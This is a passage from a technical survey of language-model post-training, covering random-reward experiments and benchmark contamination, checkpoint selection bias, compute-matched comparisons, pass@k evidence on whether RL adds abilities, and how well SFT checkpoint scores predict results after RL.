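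*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, found none on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and argues that contamination is the cause. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a Math500 problem, reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean benchmark. The results on AIME fit this account. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, but on the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model's training data, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

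*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a third account. It argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and attributes the gains to the model's strength, since a strong model writes fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. The paper also argues that its training problems don't appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but the contamination charge concerns the test problems.

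In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems to rule out leaked questions. They trained many OLMo 2 7B checkpoints with random rewards. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining gained 4.3 points on average. One taken only 5 billion tokens into midtraining started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average, because four of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Contamination therefore isn't necessary for such gains, although it may well contribute to those on Math500.

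In another experiment, both checkpoints trained on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. The midtraining checkpoint still gained more. With one set of answers, it gained 13.7 points and the other checkpoint gained 2.9. A model's current strength affects which answers it writes, but these answers were fixed, so something else about the checkpoint must matter. Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised a checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only be learning to produce answers more reliably.

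Researchers can also use random rewards as a control to test whether a gain depends on what is rewarded. Ettinger and colleagues ran this control for the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, and random rewards produced no gain. So the gains from real rewards in the same set-up probably don't come from the prompt format, the clipping or further training in itself.

The control is much weaker evidence that the test questions are clean. A model may produce memorised answers only when the reward favours them, and complete leakage of GSM8K did not visibly help even in ordinary testing. The control also covers only training from the base model, so it can't detect a leak in the Think models' SFT or DPO data.

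A flat run can also be due to chance. If half of all runs would show a gain, as with the OLMo 2 checkpoint above, a single run has a 50% chance of being flat, and four runs have a 6% chance of all being flat. The outcome also depends on the checkpoint and the task, since Mao and colleagues report large gains from random rewards for Olmo 3 7B late in midtraining, on their arithmetic problems.

### What the "before" checkpoint has already learned

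Olmo 3's base models saw instructions and reasoning in midtraining, including the Tülu 3 SFT examples, an older instruction collection (Flan), and many worked chains of reasoning. The Olmo team tested an intermediate version of this mixture with and without the instructions and reasoning, keeping the number of tokens the same. The base model averaged 48.7 on three mathematics benchmarks with them and 43.1 without them. If the team had saved this material for SFT, SFT would seem to improve the model more, even if the final model were no better.

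The choice of base checkpoint also changes how large the gain from post-training appears. The 7B model's average on the same three benchmarks was 23.5 after pretraining, 59.8 after midtraining and 54.4 after the long-document phase. A gain measured from the pretraining checkpoint therefore includes about 31 points of progress made before post-training began. If the gain is measured from the released base model instead, some of it may be recovery of the roughly 5 points lost in the long-document phase rather than new learning.

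SFT for the Instruct models began from the Think SFT checkpoint (a warm start), so its effect can be measured against either that checkpoint or the base model. On MATH, the 7B base model scores 40.0, the Think SFT checkpoint 94.4 and the Instruct SFT checkpoint 65.1. The Instruct SFT score is therefore 25 points higher than the base model's but 29 points lower than that of the checkpoint where Instruct SFT began. The base score comes from a different test set-up, so the 25-point gain is only approximate, but one comparison clearly shows a gain and the other a loss.

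**Merged checkpoints.** Some checkpoints never existed during training. A merge takes the weights θ₁ and θ₂ of two runs and combines them as

θ = α · θ₁ + (1 − α) · θ₂,

with α between 0 and 1. The score of the merged model need not lie between the scores of the two runs. The Olmo team ran midtraining of the 32B model twice with different seeds. The runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 on the mathematics average, and their merge scored 69.7. The Think SFT checkpoints are also merges, of two runs with different learning rates.

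The difference between a merged checkpoint and its predecessor includes the effect of merging, so a single number of training steps can't describe that difference. If a researcher repeats the stage once with other data and compares the result with the released merge, the new data is at a disadvantage because only the released checkpoint was merged. The comparison is fair only if both are merged or neither is. Olmo 3's 7B base model comes from a single midtraining run because merging hadn't helped in early tests, so even the two sizes of Olmo 3 have different histories.

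**Outside teachers.** DeepSeek-R1, which generated many of the SFT answers for the Think models, was trained with RL, so the Olmo SFT checkpoint was already influenced by RL before its own RL stage began. For some of the coding data, the team sampled up to 16 answers per problem from QwQ-32B and kept those that passed automatic tests, the same kind of check that RLVR uses as a reward. Comparing the SFT and RL checkpoints therefore shows the effect of adding an RL stage to a model that RL had already influenced.

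A teacher that has memorised a benchmark can also introduce contamination that no filter will find, because its answers to similar problems may pass on the required method without repeating any test question. Outside models affect stages other than SFT too. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote reasoning for midtraining, and Qwen3 32B scores the chat answers during RL. To measure a teacher's influence, a developer would have to repeat the stage with a different teacher's answers to the same prompts.

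### The best of eight checkpoints

Developers usually train each stage more than once. For the 32B Think model, the Olmo team ran SFT with four learning rates. It chose among the resulting checkpoints using the same benchmarks that it later reported, and then tested the candidates with informal questions. For DPO, it varied the learning rate and the amount of data.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score favours good luck as well as good training. Suppose eight checkpoints are equally good, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If Φ(z) is the probability that one score is less than zσ above the true level, the probability that all eight are is Φ(z)⁸. This is one half when Φ(z) = 0.917, or z = 1.39, so the best score is more than 1.39σ too high half the time. On average, it is 1.42σ too high.

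The corresponding averages are 0.56σ for the best of two checkpoints, 1.03σ for four and 1.77σ for sixteen. On GPQA, where repeated Olmo 3 evaluations have a standard deviation of 1.48 points, choosing the best of eight would add 2.1 points to the score on average without any real improvement.

Usually the candidates do differ in quality. If their true levels have a standard deviation of τ, the winner's expected excess is

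1.42 · σ² / √(σ² + τ²).

When τ equals σ, this is about 1.0σ. Selection is then worth doing, because the winner also tends to be truly better than average. Its winning score still overstates how good it is.

Choosing a checkpoint by its average over many benchmarks reduces the inflation in its scores, but some benchmarks remain much more inflated than others. With the noise levels measured for Olmo 3, choosing the best of eight equally good checkpoints by their average on ten benchmarks inflates that average by only 0.3 points. The chosen checkpoint's GPQA score is about 1.5 points too high, while its MMLU score is only 0.03 points too high, because noise in the noisiest benchmark often determines which checkpoint has the highest average.

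The bias from selecting the best-scoring checkpoint cancels in a comparison of stages if the developer chose both checkpoints from equally many candidates with similar noise, but not if someone compares a carefully selected DPO checkpoint with a substitute stage that was run once. Retesting the winner on the same questions removes the advantage it got from lucky sampled answers. If the winner happens to suit those particular questions, though, it will do well on them again, so detecting that advantage requires new questions.

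For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues therefore split their benchmarks into a development set, which they used to make decisions, and an unseen set, whose scores they did not look at while building the models.

| Skill | Development | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
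| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Instructions and chat | IFEval, AlpacaEval | IFEval-OOD, HREF |

For every skill except safety, which has no unseen benchmark, the split between development and unseen benchmarks tests the whole series of choices about data, algorithms and settings. If a stage raises the score on MATH but not on DeepMind Mathematics, the team may have tuned that stage to MATH, although the two tests also differ in content.

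Olmo 3 has a similar pair of tests: IFEval, which the team used during development, and IFBench, which it calls unseen. During RL, the 7B Think model gained 12.3 points on IFEval and 13.3 on IFBench, so selection on IFEval can't explain the improvement. But the RL prompts contain constraints from IFBench's own training set, so although the developers didn't use IFBench to make choices, it wasn't far from the training data. Scores on the two tests can also move in opposite directions. During DPO, the 32B Instruct model lost 0.4 points on IFEval and gained 6.6 on IFBench.

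Base models can rank differently on a held-out test than on the benchmarks used in development. The 7B Olmo 3 base model leads Gaperon 8B, another open model, by 38 points on the average of three mathematics benchmarks used in development. It trails by 10 points on DeepMind Mathematics, which the Olmo team did not run before release. Training data that resembles one test more than the other could cause such a reversal, so a single held-out benchmark isn't enough to determine which model is better at mathematics.

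A benchmark that was unseen for one model can also be used in developing a later one. GPQA and AGIEval English were unseen for Tülu 3, but both are in the main suite for Olmo 3 and helped select its checkpoints.

### Unequal effort

Stages of one recipe can use very different amounts of compute. The table shows the compute used for the 32B Think model's DPO and RL stages and some of their effects, with RL gains measured relative to the DPO checkpoint.

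| | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours, roughly | 1,150 | 27,000 | 140,000 |
| AIME 2025 | +4.5 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| IFEval | −3.3 | +8.4 | +13.2 |
| AlpacaEval | +9.5 | −4.4 | −9.5 |

The longer RL run gained more than DPO on AIME 2025, but it used about 120 times as much compute. To find out whether the method or the extra compute explains the larger gain, researchers can run a matched-compute comparison, which starts both methods from the same checkpoint and gives them the same amount of compute.

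Comparing two methods at the same compute budget can still be unfair, because that budget may suit one and not the other. With the compute of the DPO run, RL would have stopped after some 30 to 40 steps, long before most of its gains. With the compute of the first 750 RL steps, DPO could have used about 23 times as many pairs, but the Olmo team found that some scores stop rising or fall when DPO gets more data. Researchers learn more by training both methods at several budgets and comparing the best result each can reach at each budget.

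Anyone comparing checkpoints also has to decide what to match. GPU-hours depend on the software as well as the method. Improvements to the Olmo team's RL program raised its speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second, so the same algorithm needed less than a third of the GPU-hours to process the same number of tokens. Matching the number of training tokens avoids this dependence, but it ignores the compute used to generate answers, which is most of the compute in RL. SFT on a teacher's answers appears to need little compute partly because the total usually leaves out both the teacher's training and the generation of the data.

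A fair comparison also gives both methods the same total tuning budget, counts failed runs toward it, and tests the chosen checkpoints on questions that weren't used to choose them.

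## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

In most published comparisons, RL mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In some experiments, it has also let models solve problems they had failed hundreds of times. Pass@1 can't separate these effects, because a rise from 0% to 40% on one problem counts as much as a rise from 50% to 90% on another. Researchers therefore also look at pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

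### Pass@k and crossing curves

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p, so researchers draw n answers and count the correct ones, c. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n answers, and C(n − c, k) of these selections contain only wrong answers. The estimate for one problem is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

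and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. With eight answers, two of them correct, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. Inserting c/n = 0.25 for p in the first formula gives only 0.68, and this shortcut is too low on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code generation, traces the estimator to the 2021 paper on OpenAI's Codex model. It requires that the answers are independent draws from the model and that n is reasonably large compared with k.

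Suppose model A solves 60% of the problems with probability 0.9 per attempt, and model B solves 80% with probability 0.5. Neither model ever solves its remaining problems.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 54% | 59% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 40% | 60% | 75% | 80% |

B scores higher than A once each has two attempts per problem. If B is the checkpoint before RL and A is the one after, RL has made the model much more reliable but has removed its ability to solve at least a fifth of all the problems.

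### Base models that overtake their RL versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models from 7B to 32B with their RL versions, on six benchmarks from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested programming and visual mathematics, where RL had started from instruction-tuned models. The RL models led with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model led its RL version by about 9 points at k = 128.

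Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already contains the reasoning that its RL version uses. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly every problem that the RL model solved. They also read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it had answered correctly, but in less than 5% of attempts. For 24 of these problems, at least one solution used sound reasoning.

Their third argument uses perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model. It is the exponential of the average of −log p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. On two AIME problems, the RL model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, so Yue and colleagues infer that the base model could well have written them. This is weaker evidence, because a few decisive tokens can be very unlikely without raising the average much. In a 1,000-token answer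 where the base model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If ten of the tokens have a probability of 0.01 instead, the perplexity rises to 1.16, but the chance of sampling all ten is 10⁻²⁰.

Such tokens seem to matter. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and then built a hybrid of the base and RL models. The hybrid generates text with the base model, but uses the RL model's most probable next token wherever it differs from the base model's. This happens at about 4% of positions. The table gives pass@k on 120 AIME problems.

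| | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| RL model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

The base model matches the RL model at 256 attempts, as the work of Yue and colleagues would predict. But the hybrid has nearly all of the RL model's accuracy at k = 1 and solves more problems than the RL model at k = 256, so a model can gain accuracy without losing variety. The hybrid's lead over the base model at k = 256 could still be due to chance. Part of the RL gain can also be achieved without training. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, pass@1 rose from 10.0 to 13.2, about a third of the gain from RL.

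### Lucky guesses and unfinished answers

With enough attempts, a model can solve a problem by luck. An earlier paper also called *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. Random guessing among those 30 would solve 66% of the problems with 32 attempts and 99% with 128. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% with 256 attempts. Luck helps a model more when its answers are more varied. In the AIME tests by Zhang and colleagues, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the RL model.

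Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a probability of at least τ. For the imaginary models above, B leads by 80% to 60% at τ = 0.2, but A leads by 60% to 0% at τ = 0.8. On mathematics problems that differed from the training problems, GRPO raised the share from 14.9% to 22.7% at τ = 0.2 and from 1.1% to 12.0% at τ = 0.8. The gain at τ = 0.2 doesn't prove that the model acquired a new ability, because a problem whose success rate rises from 10% to 25% counts as newly covered. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in programming, where guessing can't explain it because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

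Token limits complicate the comparison in the other direction, because RL can raise a score just by teaching the model to finish in time. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with their starting models, all of which already wrote long reasoning. Yang splits each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- **Finishing:** more answers end before the token limit.
- **Reliability:** more of the finished answers are correct.
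- **Reach:** the RL model solves problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

For four of the 20, the starting model often hit the token limit used in training. On physics problems, these four gained an average of 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability, while the other 16 gained 0.2 from finishing and 3.2 from reliability. Reach added an average of 0.3 points across all 20, and at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved. Just five held up after further sampling and a reading of the solutions.

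These results suggest that RL seldom extends what a model with long reasoning can solve, but they depend on the definition of reach. Yang excludes problems where the starting model was never right but left some answers unfinished. Counting them would raise the reach of ProRL v2, a model from a project on prolonged RL, to 6.7 points, though the starting model might have solved some of them with more tokens.

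### Problems the starting model never solved

A model's total score can stay the same while it starts solving some problems and stops solving others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems and tracked individual test problems. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others. Pass@256 can therefore fall even though the model can solve some new problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model lost, as well as the final score.

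The formula for pass@k suggests why the losses dominate. If a model solves a problem about once in every eight attempts, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already prefers.

Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts were wrong. GRPO gets no signal when every attempt fails, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting a baseline. Training therefore lowered the probability of those answers. Afterward, the model's pass@256 on difficult benchmarks was higher than the base model's.

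Partial credit can also provide a training signal when a model never fully solves a problem. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only complete solutions. They then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed, before switching to the strict reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the trained model solved the entire family.

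This is the clearest example of RL producing an ability that the starting model lacked for practical purposes. The starting model's success rate may still have been above zero, since no success in 12,800 attempts is compatible with an average rate of about 0.02%. The result also depended on a reward for partial progress, which is easy to build for programs but not for a mathematics problem with one final answer. In the same project, RL-trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of familiar tasks but mostly failed when a task needed a qualitatively different solution.

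Common benchmarks contain few problems that can show whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. According to *MATH-Beyond* (2025), many open base models already solve nearly every problem in MATH-500 and AIME 2024 at least once in 1,024 attempts. The paper provides 181 problems that at least one model of up to 8B parameters fails to solve in that many attempts, including 41 that none of the base models it tested could solve.

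### Combining skills the model already has

A model may be able to do each step of a task but not combine them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can teach a model to do this. They invented biographies and used SFT to teach a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model two separate skills, recalling facts from its training and reading new facts from the prompt. Some questions need both. For example, to answer what the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor does for a living, the model has to find the editor in the prompt and recall the partner from its training.

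They then ran GRPO on such combined questions from different SFT checkpoints. When RL started from the checkpoint that had learned both separate skills, the resulting model still clearly outperformed that checkpoint at k = 512. When RL started from a checkpoint trained directly on combined questions, the resulting model's lead had disappeared by k = 32. Checkpoints that had learned only one of the skills gained much less from RL than the one that had learned both.

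Cheng and colleagues say that RL created new strategies in the first case. That may be too strong, because the checkpoint with both skills already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly, depending on how unfamiliar they were, so RL had plenty of successes to reinforce. The experiment does show that the same algorithm on the same type of question can either add abilities or only make existing ones more reliable, depending on the SFT data used beforehand.

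Other experiments give conflicting results on how much preparation RL needs. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's ability from two-part problems to longer chains when the SFT data had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could already perform the individual steps. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier study in which RL did teach a model to combine steps. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills could rarely combine them.

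RL on combined problems works better than RL on single problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of existing problems chained together, then tested them on chains of three. A 4B model trained this way reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after RL on the single problems. For a 30B model, accuracy was 78% compared with 58%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and puzzles that required new arrangements of operations.

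When RL makes a model more reliable at individual steps, the model can appear to gain a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each of 20 steps right with a probability of 0.7, it completes the chain in 0.08% of attempts, and its pass@128 is about 10%. If RL raises the probability per step to 0.95, the model succeeds in 36% of attempts. RL has made the task practical without teaching the model a new step, so whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether "ability" refers to the steps or the whole task.

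### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

A related claim is that SFT teaches a model only its training examples, while RL teaches it something it can apply elsewhere. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), the phrase "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from a 2025 study of synthetic tasks by Chu and colleagues, and later work reported similar results for mathematics. Cheng and colleagues also saw this contrast. SFT on combined questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar patterns but 18% on questions with a type of relationship absent from the training questions. When RL and further SFT started from the checkpoint with both separate skills and used the same 12,800 training questions, RL's accuracy on these unfamiliar questions was more than twice as high.

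GRPO trains on several answers to each question, so giving SFT the same number of questions doesn't give it the same amount of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and testing it on twelve tasks from other areas. RL with eight answers per problem raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. The researchers then gave SFT progressively more of what RL had received.

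| SFT data matched to RL by | Training answers | Result outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Problems, one correct answer each | About 15,000 | Clearly below RL |
| Problems solved during RL, one correct answer each | About 10,000 | Better than the row above |
| Number of correct answers | About 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| Number of all answers, including wrong ones | About 138,000 | About equal to RL |

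The source of the answers also mattered. When SFT used one answer per problem, answers from the RL-trained model worked better than those from the larger Qwen3-14B. With the full number of answers, SFT on a mixture of 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B beat RL itself. But most of that mixture came from the RL-trained model, so SFT was partly passing on the gains from RL.

Some of the apparent generalisation may also be due to answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2, the RL model scored 45.7, and the model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1. Random choice would give about 10, so a score of 1.1 almost certainly means that the scoring program found no valid choice in most answers. MMLU-Pro and BigBenchHard together account for more than half of RL's total gain on the twelve tasks. Hou and colleagues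 show that more and better-matched data can close the gap, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the gap was due to reasoning.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also finds that ordinary SFT can generalise as well as RL, or better, if the training data suit the task. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* adds that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old skills rather than whether it applies new ones elsewhere. Models trained with RL tend to stay closer to the starting model and so forget less, which can look like better generalisation.

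### Algorithm, data or length of training

How much RL lowers pass@k at large k depends partly on the algorithm. Yue and colleagues ran six RL algorithms with the same data and settings, and the gap between the RL model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256 was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all of them. But all six are similar in how they treat problems the model can already solve. Chen and colleagues left out most updates on such problems. On OlympiadBench, a plain policy gradient lowered pass@256 from 78.5 to 68.7, while their method kept it at 78.5. Their method's pass@1 was 37.1, compared with 39.6 for GRPO, so a developer who cares only about the first answer would still prefer GRPO.

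Whether a study finds that RL teaches new abilities depends mostly on the training problems and the reward. In the controlled experiments of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining. There was no gain when pretraining had already covered the problems or when they were much too hard. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike RL, extends the range of problems a model can solve. That result also depends on the training data, because they compared an RL model with one trained off-policy on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

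The data a model is trained on before RL also affect how it reasons afterward. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) counted how often models write "wait" to interrupt and check themselves. A Qwen2.5-32B base model never used the word. After RL, it solved 91% of MATH-500 but wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. The Olmo 3 base model already used the word, and RL without SFT raised the frequency of "wait" on GSM8K from 4.6 to 17.1 per 1,000 tokens.

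The evidence conflicts on whether longer training helps. Chen and colleagues found that going from five passes through the training problems to 20 raised pass@1 by only 0.4 points on two benchmarks and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6. The ProRL project reached the opposite conclusion. According to Sun and colleagues, its prolonged RL training extended what the model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as puzzles with shapes made of letters. Across Yang's 20 models, the number of training steps barely correlated with robust gains in reach (0.13). A plausible explanation is that extra steps help when they introduce problems the model can't yet solve and do harm when they repeat familiar ones. Testing this would require long and short runs on both kinds of data.

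RL's effect on pass@k also depends on the starting checkpoint. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO raised pass@k on AIME for k up to 32, and that RL applied directly to the base model raised pass@32. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, RL directly from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but RL after SFT on the same checkpoint raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. So we can't infer from the Olmo 3 base-model result what RL does after SFT and DPO. Results up to k = 32 also can't rule out a crossing at a larger k, such as the one at k = 256 for Qwen3-4B.

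## Is the best-scoring checkpoint the best start for the next stage?

A higher-scoring checkpoint is often a better start for the next stage, but not reliably enough for developers to choose by score alone. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, ran RL from dozens of SFT checkpoints of two models. The checkpoints' rankings before and after RL matched only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.78. The highest-scoring SFT checkpoint usually didn't lead to the best final model.

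### What RL needs from its starting point

GRPO learns only from prompts where some attempts succeed and others fail. Suppose checkpoint A always solves half of the training problems and never solves the rest, while checkpoint B solves every problem 40% of the time. A has the higher pass@1, 50% against 40%. But with eight attempts per problem, none of A's problems produce both successes and failures, while about 98% of B's do (1 − 0.4⁸ − 0.6⁸). GRPO therefore can't improve A, but it can raise B's pass@1 well above 50%.

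Long SFT can make a model more like A, because repeating the same examples concentrates its probabilities on one way of continuing. Researchers measure this concentration with entropy, which at each position is −Σ p · log p over all possible next tokens. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, and if their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06. At very low entropy, a model's eight attempts are nearly identical and tend to succeed or fail together.

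Answer length also matters, because an RL attempt that runs out of tokens before stating a result usually gets no reward. A checkpoint that writes long answers can score well on a test with a generous token limit and still be a poor start for RL with a tighter one.

*SignalReasoner* (2026), a report on a 3B model for signal-processing mathematics, describes a typical case. RL from the final SFT checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than RL from an earlier one, which the developers attribute to lost entropy. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), over-trained checkpoints had larger gradients during RL than moderately trained ones, yet their weights moved less and their reward rose less. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), several passes through the data help when SFT is the last stage, but too many may be undesirable when RL follows.

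### How well SFT scores predicted results after RL

Kang and colleagues studied two decisions that an SFT team makes. In the "dataset-level" setting, they took all examples from one source and varied the number of examples and passes. In the "instance-level" setting, they fixed the training procedure at one pass and varied which examples they used. They trained some checkpoints on the shortest answers, some on the longest, and others on random samples or mixtures.

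They then ran GRPO at least four times for each SFT recipe, tested several checkpoints from each run and reported the best result. Scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks with 64 answers per question. The whole study took more than a million GPU-hours.

They compared the SFT checkpoint's pass@1 with two other predictors. One is the loss on reasoning examples held out from the SFT data. After many passes over the training data, pass@1 can keep rising while this loss also rises, a sign that the model is memorising its examples. The other is pass@64, estimated from 256 answers per question. If RL mainly turns occasional successes into frequent ones, pass@64 indicates how many questions the model could learn to answer reliably.

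The first number in each cell is the rank correlation between predicted and actual results. The second is R², the share of the variation in final scores that the prediction explains. To calculate R², Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to about half of the checkpoints, predicted the rest, and averaged over 100 random splits.

| Setting and model | Checkpoints | SFT pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
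|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset-level, Llama 3 8B | 16 | 0.75, 0.64 | 0.94, 0.88 | 0.95, 0.88 |
| Dataset-level, Mistral NeMo 12B | 10 | 0.78, 0.29 | 0.90, 0.79 | 0.92, 0.57 |
| Instance-level, Llama 3 8B | 17 | 0.69, 0.58 | – | 0.94, 0.92 |
| Instance-level, Mistral NeMo 12B | 12 | 0.70, 0.73 | – | 0.98, 0.98 |

Both alternatives beat pass@1 wherever they apply. Held-out loss doesn't apply in the instance-level setting, because each selection has its own kind of text, and a lower loss may only mean that the text is easier to predict.

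The near-perfect correlations for Mistral are based on few models. The instance-level figure is an average over three groups with different SFT budgets, so each group has about four checkpoints. In a group of four, swapping two checkpoints with adjacent ranks lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. In the dataset-level setting, the R² values for Mistral also varied by 0.26 to 0.38 between splits, which is too much to tell whether held-out loss or pass@64 is the better predictor there.

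Repeating training examples was one cause of misleading SFT scores. On MATH-500, Llama trained on varied, unrepeated data scored 5% lower after SFT than Llama trained on repeated data, but 5.94% higher after RL. Moderate repetition still helped. For the same SFT compute, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

SFT scores were similarly misleading for models trained on short examples. These examples raised SFT scores faster than random examples did but led to lower scores after RL. Kang and colleagues explain that short answers are closer to what the model already writes, so the model learns them easily but gains less of the reasoning that RL could build on.

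A third model, Qwen3-4B-Base, behaved differently. SFT raised its score substantially, but after RL most versions did no better than the base model trained with RL alone, and some did clearly worse. SFT on the longest answers, or on a mixture of the longest and shortest, helped. Kang and colleagues left Qwen out of the prediction tests because most of its final scores were too close together. The evidence for their predictors therefore comes from only two models, one RL algorithm and one subject, mathematics.

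### Where the predictors fail

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the SFT loss instead of the data in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 19 models on logic puzzles, then gave them all the same RL. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training only on tokens to which the model already assigned fairly high probability gave the best score before RL and the worst after it. Pass@k rankings didn't always hold after RL either, so a predictor that works across datasets may fail across loss functions.

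The relationship can even be negative. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), the correlation between pass@1 before RL and the best pass@10 during RL was −0.75 within one family of checkpoints. This result may differ from Kang and colleagues' because checkpoints from progressively longer SFT differ mainly in how over-trained they are, whereas some of the recipes in the *Quagmires* study really were better than others.

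The paper recommends checking entropy before RL, but Olmo 3 is a counterexample. The 7B Think model had lower entropy after DPO than after SFT, yet the DPO checkpoint was the better start on average in the two-by-two experiment. It also had the higher pass@k on AIME, so pass@k was the better guide here, since varied attempts help only if some of them are correct. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* likewise suggests pass@k as a low-compute indicator of whether RL will help a pretraining checkpoint.

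Zhang and colleagues trace the reversals to a mismatch between the model that wrote the SFT answers and the model that RL will train. SFT may teach the first step of a solution that the student would almost never complete by itself. Their method, PEAR, therefore multiplies the loss on token t by

G_t = Π π(y_j | x, y_<j) / π_data(y_j | x, y_<j),

where the product runs over all later tokens j of the example and π_data is the model that wrote it. If the rest of the answer has a probability of 0.72 under the writer and 0.09 under the student, the weight is 0.125. In practice, PEAR also limits extreme ratios and discounts distant tokens.

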